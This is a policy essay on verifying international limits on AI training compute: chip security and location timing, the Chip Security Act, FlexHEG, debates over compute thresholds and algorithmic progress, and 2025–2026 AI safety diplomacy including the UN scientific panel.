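Commercial security features mostly protect a chip's user from outsiders. In treaty verification, the likely attacker is the owner, who can work on the chip in a laboratory for as long as necessary. CNAS therefore distinguishes between tamper-proof hardware, which nobody can alter, and tamper-evident hardware, on which any attempt leaves a permanent trace. Like Shavit, CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough if inspectors occasionally examine the chips. It estimates that leading firms could provide adequate security with 18 months to four years of work.

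Ansari considers three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid licence fees would mostly look for software flaws, which existing methods can largely handle. A well-funded group might also measure or disturb individual chips. A state could open a chip in a laboratory and rewire it with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. It could do more damage by planting a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it. Occasional inspections for tampering would not reveal such a flaw, since nobody would have tampered with the chip after it left the factory.

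### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is closer to use than metering or licensing. Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Malaysia. In the method that Scher and Thiergart had listed, a trusted server nearby sends the chip a new random message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance can be at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second and *t* is the time there and back. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, which puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km from mainland China, the chip can't be there. A reply that takes 15 milliseconds sets the limit at 2,250 km, which is no longer enough to tell.

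Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip in the first case is probably within 1,000 km. The verifier can't rely on that, because a smuggler might have a faster link. Slow networks and the time needed for signing make the chip seem farther away than it is, never closer. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, and verifiers need servers close to the places they want to check. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

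The Center for AI Safety, which supports the method, puts its accuracy at about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) requires timing the round trip to within about 0.2 milliseconds. Either figure is usually good enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also can't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without moving it.

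The method still depends on keeping the chip's key secret from its owner. An owner who had the key could use a small device near the server to answer in the chip's place. The method could save honest owners work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that they could use it to prove their chips had not gone to a banned buyer.

### The Chip Security Act

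In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require such checks on exported chips, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that researchers had already demonstrated the timing method on H100s. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification.

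The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what the approved bill required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relayed a congressional statement that described location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *Chip Security Act passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the bill did not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown, and that they could count existing security practices towards compliance.

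By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final version. The act was then close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet voted on that version. It would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so a company might be able to comply through inventory monitoring, without timing anything.

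On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can report a chip's location for American audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives Nvidia's count of more than 100,000 monitored chips, which is well under 1% of the world's stock. According to Voltgrid News, nobody outside Nvidia has checked that number, and the requirement has no start date.

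So far this is a tool for one government to supervise foreign buyers. It gives China no way of checking American data centres.

### FlexHEG: a second processor beside the first

A chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, to address this problem. Two of its four authors worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

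In the design Ansari describes, a small "guarantee processor" sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data pass through it on their way in or out. It counts operations, records hashes of the training data and signs the results. It can also enforce a rule by withholding permission to run. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger deletion of its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. The rules are software, so the parties could change them after the chips leave the factory.

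The count could also support claims about what a chip has not done. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a chip performs about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. If signed records show that 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP went into answering customers' questions, less than 4% of the work remains unexplained. A verifier could add up the unexplained FLOP across all of a state's chips and check whether the total would be enough for a forbidden training run.

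One option in the proposal is a licence that all of a defined group of governments, or a majority of them, must approve. If licences expire by default and all five members of a group must approve them, any one member can shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Under majority rule, three members would have to withhold their signatures, but three could also outvote the other two and shut down their chips. Petrie and colleagues concede, in a passage Ansari quotes, that fully automatic checking on the chip is "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

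Some of the parts exist. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for secure processors, and Nvidia has been extending its secure enclaves from single chips to whole racks. But when Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG design, tested it against physical attacks, or published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simple rules.

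### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's paper rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari also assesses how well each would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies.

National regulators come off best. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, and so is software that recognizes AI training from power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, without deliberate disguise, it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. For a treaty, most of the mechanisms Ansari considers central are still in research:

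| Mechanism for a treaty | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chip-making equipment and factories | Currently deployable in part, otherwise near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Requires research |
| Proof of training | Requires research |
| FlexHEG claims | Requires research |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires research |

Location tracking is feasible in the near term if software does the timing, but it requires research if the hardware must also resist tampering. Joint approval of training runs by several governments is speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has worked out what should happen when one government fails to respond.

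The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work rather than the judgment of an expert panel, and secret projects may be further along. But the ratings broadly agree with those of Scher and Thiergart.

Ansari worries that the research may finish too late. Governments could mandate new chip features because a few companies make all the most advanced chips, but that leverage may not last. Ansari takes the development time of up to four years from the CNAS report and adds four more for the new chips to spread, for a total of roughly six to eight years, or 2032 to 2034 if counted from 2026. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the leverage is gone by about 2032, which is also the earliest the new chips would be widespread. In the optimistic scenario, it is gone by about 2036. Both dates are rough guesses.

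### Objections and replies

Features built into new chips do not cover the chips already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a partial solution, a simple licence delivered as a firmware update, which existing chips with common security features might support within a year. But the owner would have to install the update, and a state that planned to cheat could leave it off some chips. Inspectors would therefore still have to find the old chips, the same difficulty Shavit had raised about his directory.

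Another worry is that whoever controls the design could abuse it. A government able to switch off chips abroad could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, and an oppressive one could use a chip registry against its own citizens. A blogger writing as struct (2024) compared the CNAS and RAND proposals to digital rights management, the technical locks that limit what buyers can do with films or games. Supporters reply that several governments could share control of the licences, but Ansari rates this arrangement as speculative. Building chips that only report is simpler. The text of the Chip Security Act that the Center for AI Safety quotes takes this approach, and rules out reading the law as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An agreement that relied on reports alone would need another way to punish violations.

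China has already shown how it might react to American controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company sold there, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may also look for chips without embedded American controls. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests publishing a chip's design and using imaging to check that the finished chip matches it, so that the buyer need not trust the manufacturer. This might help, but it is still being researched, and it would also have to cover Chinese-designed AI chips, because the United States would want the same assurance about those. Partly for this reason, later researchers turned to devices outside the chip, which each side could build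 for itself.

A mechanism that lets a regulator stop a chip might also let an intruder stop it. The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks create no backdoor, because they would use communication channels that Nvidia already operates and transparent software that the owner controls. This is a good argument for location checks, but it doesn't cover licences. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves in Intel's processors, despite years of commercial development. CNAS wants a security module that blocks any chip without up-to-date firmware, so that repairs reach every chip quickly. Attackers would then have a strong reason to steal the key that signs those updates. CNAS recommended offering public prizes for finding flaws, and trying the mechanisms in less hostile settings before relying on them for chips exported to China.

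## 2024 to 2026: whether counting computing power still works

Inspections, satellite images and chip features all help a verifier find or measure large amounts of computing power. That is useful only if a dangerous AI system needs a large amount. By 2024, American and EU rules for companies relied on this assumption. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

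*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating AI through its hardware, but concedes that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it describes.

### Compute as a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds "shortsighted". Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion weights rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. She also noted that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The American order had a lower threshold of 10^23 for biology models, and one model had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing a greater risk.

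Hooker found the FLOP count ambiguous. Some models consist of many specialized parts and use only a few of them for each answer, and the rules didn't specify whether to count the training of all the parts. The parties would have to settle such questions in the treaty's text.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied to her directly but accepted much of her argument. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. None of these links is perfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. But a developer can calculate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model. Using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a threshold at that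 level spares small firms. They therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would go through tests, and the results would determine which precautions the developer had to take.

This is a good defence of a domestic rule, because a regulator that catches a harmless model can clear it after testing. It is weaker for a treaty that caps training runs, where the FLOP count is the rule and no testing follows. A rival state also cares most about the opposite error, which is missing a dangerous model because it was trained with less compute than the limit.

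### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. The best-known estimate of how fast this happens comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues (not the Ho of the 2023 paper on institutions). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the estimate as a halving of the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or an almost threefold drop each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of a three- to fourfold drop each year.

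Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI researcher measured how fast the lowest compute used to reach each of a series of test scores fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

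The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure measures catching up, meaning how quickly others can match an existing ability with less computing power. It includes the later stages of training and any help from copying a leader's model. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the long initial run on large amounts of data. Catching up is the more relevant measure for a treaty meant to keep a known ability out of reach.

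The data are also thin. At individual score levels, the MIRI researcher's estimates ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result depended heavily on two models made with unusually large amounts of compute. Removing them lowered the higher estimate from 57 to 44 and left the lower one at 16. The researcher forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

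Estimates of the rate of progress also depend on statistical assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says its author once assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how many FLOP it would take three years later if the requirement fell at different rates, and how many chips a developer would need to finish the training in 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second.

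| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP after three years | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,070 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 134 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | about 29 |
| 20-fold | 1.25 × 10^22 | about 4 |

Even the slowest of these rates would make inspection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten found that a hidden site with 1,000 chips is hard to spot. One with 134 would be harder still. Shavit's random checks would also have to increase. In his scenario with 10 million chips, catching a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 7,700 checks a year. After three years at the threefold rate, catching a run with the same result would take about 208,000, and at the sixfold rate about 1.7 million. The last two rows of the table are the least certain, because they assume that very fast rates continue for three years.

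*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which most language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, the outlook for verification could be better, because much of the progress came from building ever larger runs, which a cap would stop, and a small secret run would benefit less.

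This is suggestive, but the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for modern models are extrapolations over five orders of magnitude. Abilities have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, and the Epoch author thinks better data explains this more easily.

### Gains after the initial training

A model can also do better if it spends more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at length or trying several answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

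10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

It would pass under the European threshold while performing like a model well above the American one.

Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, whatever the user spends. But laboratories were raising that point quickly, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Cost is the other limit. Training a large model is a one-time expense, but relying on extra inference raises the cost of every question and means the same chips can run far fewer copies. This should make stolen weights less valuable. The cost would matter less to a government that wanted the extra ability only for a few important tasks.

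Laboratories can also feed the results of this extra computation back into training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It searched through many continuations before each move, and its developers then trained it to predict the outcome of the search. The next version started with better predictions, and the process repeated. Language models can improve in a similar way by training on their own successful proofs or programs.

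Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute because they thought later stages usually added about 1% to the total and were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. That recommendation now looks dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests. The EU's law suggests counting all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including for generating training data.

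A broader definition doesn't make the count easier to verify. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, in which a model produces attempts at a task, so chips doing it may look as if they are serving customers. Scher and Thiergart favoured slow links between groups of chips, but these would not stop most of this work. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference, but inspectors would then have to establish what kind of training a model had received.

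Monitoring how states use finished models is harder still. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. They work best when the company running the model cooperates. It rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### Training spread over several sites

Most inspection schemes are designed to find one large data centre. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let several sites of about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Six such sites could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days if the links between them slowed the run only slightly. Each site would draw only about 5 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, half the level above which satellite images have reliably revealed data centres.

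Without an agreement, developers have good reasons to keep large runs in a few big buildings. Under a ban, a cheating state would have a reason to spread a run across smaller sites, even though this is slower. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, which is one reason they prefer to track chips. The state still needs about 30,000 chips, however it divides them. The seriousness of the problem depends largely on how much speed a state would lose by spreading a run of this size across secret sites, which neither argument shows.

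### Copying a leader, and DeepSeek

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's abilities using about 3% as much training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting the new model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the original. A state could therefore stay under a limit while benefiting from someone else's training run that far exceeded it.

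In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. It seemed to have caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. Researchers had long expected the compute needed for a given ability to fall, and R1 was a prominent example from a country whose supply of advanced chips the United States was trying to restrict. The release also showed that rules on training can't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through computing hardware partly obsolete.

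DeepSeek still needed a good deal of compute. Epoch estimates that training a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp of September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold, but a training run of that size would take about 1,100 chips 100 days at the speed used above.

How well an agreement could slow followers depends partly on why they can catch up with so little computing power. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look different enough to explain this. The Epoch author thinks better data, some of it written by other models, accounts for much of the difference. A reader of the MIRI post pointed out that restraining the leaders would slow everyone if followers depend on the leaders' models for such data. It would slow followers less if they are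 catching up mainly through better methods. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models, which are trained on other models' outputs, still found very fast progress, so distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Lower limits, fewer chips or less time

The obvious solution is to let the threshold change. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold, and Hooker proposed one that would adjust automatically each year based on the models released. Heim and Koessler mention setting it a fixed distance below the largest model. Both formulas would probably raise the threshold as training runs grow, so a regulator with limited staff would have fewer models to oversee than under a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and 81 of them 10^26.

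A treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach needs to lower its computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a limit that starts at 10^26 operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. Raising the limit in step with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, would instead bring it to 1.25 × 10^28, more than 3,000 times higher.

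Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling compute threshold to hamper the search for hidden sites most, though it would also make monitoring known chips more expensive. The strictest draft they compare would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and later-stage training at 10^23 FLOP. It would also require monitoring of training from 10^22 FLOP and of any group of more than 16 H100s.

Other proposals limit hardware directly. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would cap chip production and two would cap the speed of a computing installation at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP a second, the nominal speed of about 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A limit on a country's total stock of chips would cover both training and inference, in any number of buildings, and inspectors would have to count chips rather than interpret what they compute. But it would restrict ordinary business as well as dangerous projects,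 so governments might find it harder to accept. Better algorithms would also keep increasing what the permitted chips could do.

Slowing progress in those algorithms would mean restricting research, as some later proposals for an agreement would do. Chip monitoring would do little to enforce such restrictions, because this research can need little compute. The largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 10^18 FLOP, which one chip can perform in roughly 42 minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much the restrictions could slow the fall in required compute.

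Supporters of an agreement can also reply that it needs to hold only for some years, while researchers work on safety or governments negotiate something better. How many years depends on how fast the required computing power falls. A 100-day run that needs 29,000 chips today would fit into a site of 1,000 after about three years if the requirement falls threefold a year, less than two years at sixfold, and about 13 months at 20-fold. These periods assume that inspectors rely on finding buildings. If they also track chips from the factory, a cheating state must first obtain 1,000 chips that nobody is watching. How hard that is depends largely on how many of the possibly one million or so unaccounted-for chips inspectors find at the start. The agreement might also slow the fall in required computing power, since researchers measured these rates while the leading companies were free to build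 larger models for others to learn from.

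## 2025: governments retreat from joint AI safety diplomacy

Limits on chips or training runs require governments willing to negotiate them. For about fifteen months, the leading AI powers seemed to be moving toward such negotiations. In November 2023, Britain hosted the summit it had announced that June. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that the most capable AI models might cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

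A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a plan for AI safety institutes to cooperate. That November, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China. Its mission statement (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

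The network had no inspectors and no right to enter anyone's data centre, and governments had never set up a way to check on each other. In 2025 they therefore withdrew only political support for joint work on safety.

### Paris and the change of names

The third summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the summit's statement builds on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. But the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada shifts the emphasis, giving priority to the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. It lists safety among desirable qualities, after human rights and ethics. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, and reported that the United States and Britain had refused to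 sign.

Their reasons for refusing differed. A British government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain therefore objected partly because the statement did too little about serious risks.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change".

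That was at least partly true, because the government still counted loss of control among the dangers of AI after the name change. In a written statement on 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would evaluate adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and assess the state of international competition.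 It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Much of the technical work could continue under this mandate, since testing a rival's model takes skills that would also be needed under a treaty. But CAISI was to use those skills on behalf of the United States, and its mandate did not include reassuring anyone else.

The network changed its name last, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still lists the United States and the nine other founders as members.

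In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. Canada's institute separately wanted evaluators to publish their methods but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. This trade-off between openness and security is a mild form, among friendly countries, of the one Coe and Vaynman describe for arms inspections.

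Better tests could eventually help states enforce a rule on dangerous abilities. But the guidance doesn't solve the problem Scher and Thiergart raised of how to confirm that a distrusted developer has submitted its real model.

### Washington rejects global governance

On 24 September 2025, the UN Security Council debated AI and international security. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes this as a refusal of any international oversight. Kratsios also called concern about existential risk (the possibility of AI destroying humanity) an ideological fixation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects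 the two positions, since a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept rules against it. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on preventing or handling AI disasters.

The speech left room for two governments to monitor each other directly, because Kratsios objected to international bodies with authority over AI, and bilateral monitoring would not need one. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, he praises "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and promises to work through "dealmaking and diplomacy", though he was talking mainly about exporting American technology. Trump and Xi discussed AI bilaterally in 2026.

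Russia had doubts about the UN's role too. Its representative questioned whether AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate and complained that Western states were overrepresented there. China, by contrast, wanted the UN to play "a central role".

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). On 20 February, Kratsios repeated there that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The next day, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration.

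These two positions were compatible because the declaration required so little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also describes its principles as voluntary. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number of endorsements at 91, including international organizations. By signing, the United States formally returned to joint declarations about a year after Paris. But Cihon and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that agreements often gain members by dropping obligations, and New Delhi fits that pattern.

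### What continued

The International AI Safety Report began as a project of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs it, told the Security Council that 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN had mandated it, and that more than 100 independent experts were working on it. The report covers what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and where researchers disagree. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and a second followed in February 2026, with Britain still providing the secretariat.

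The UN created two further bodies while the United States was withdrawing its support. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the August 2025 resolution that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel assesses research, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy.

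On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote in the General Assembly on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Panel. It called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the nominees by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement, but it supported an independent panel and asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

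The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with growing AI capabilities. It also says that governments need scientific evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The report was meant to inform the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the first since an opening debate in New York in September 2025. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

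At the Security Council debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu recalled that China had proposed a world AI cooperation organization in 2025. He presented it alongside an action plan on AI governance and an offer of 200 training programmes for developing countries. He also criticized the "decoupling" of economies and what he called artificial technological barriers, evidently referring to policies like the American chip controls. Ma supported human control over AI and opposed an arms race, but he did not suggest that the organization would inspect anyone. As he described it, the organization would be closer to the bodies for spreading access to AI that Ho and colleagues discussed in 2023 than to an IAEA.

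Senior Chinese and Western researchers also kept meeting unofficially through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. In a September 2024 statement from Venice, the group called for international funds to pay for research on AI safety and verification, including verification methods that protect secrets. It met again in Shanghai in July 2025, after the Paris summit and the renaming of the American institute. Such meetings can produce a shared list of dangers and keep specialists in touch, but they can't commit governments to anything, and outsiders can't easily tell how much officials listen.

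### How close are these bodies to an IPCC?

In 2023, supporters of an IPCC for AI hoped that a shared assessment of the dangers would make limits easier to negotiate, while sceptics expected it to be too slow. The Panel was faster than the sceptics expected. It published its preliminary report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years.

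The Panel's faster schedule leaves less time for review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC's long cycle allows extensive review of drafts. The Panel can also issue short briefs between its annual reports, and these get less scientific scrutiny. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission to the Panel's designers from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, had recommended that each working group publish a report every six months, first as a public draft, so that the annual report could build on these reports.

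The Panel and the IPCC differ more in how governments take part. Governments review the IPCC's key summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the Panel is designed to keep governments, companies and the UN itself from influencing them. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a larger role. The Panel's independence protects the science from political bargaining, but it also means no government has endorsed the conclusions.

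The US government has objected to the Panel's existence. According to the Panel's figures, reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The United States' agreement therefore matters most for any limit on compute, but it is the country least committed to the Panel's assessment.

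The Panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, so they would have trouble judging the Panel's conclusions for themselves. The Panel has to work from existing research, while companies own much of the relevant data. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between bodies with separate leaders.

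A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls the Panel's report "a step from advocacy to implementation". The UN has indeed carried out its plan to create a panel. The Panel can help governments decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to limit, but it cannot find out whether a state is building one. Bengio treated verification as a separate task, telling the Security Council that agreements would need new technology for it, as nuclear agreements had, because "countries may not trust each other".

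### Did research change with the diplomacy?

Researchers were already working on technical verification before the Paris summit. Baker and Shavit published their work on verifying limits to training in 2023, and the CNAS and RAND reports on chip features, the first FlexHEG proposal and both catalogues of verification methods came out in 2024. These dates don't fit well with the simple history Bengio's argument suggests, in which trust between governments collapsed and researchers then turned from designing institutions to designing technical mechanisms.

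Academic papers also take time to produce. The 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues and the Brundage report each drew on meetings held the year before publication. If the events of 2025 redirected researchers, most of the effect should appear in work from late 2025 onwards.

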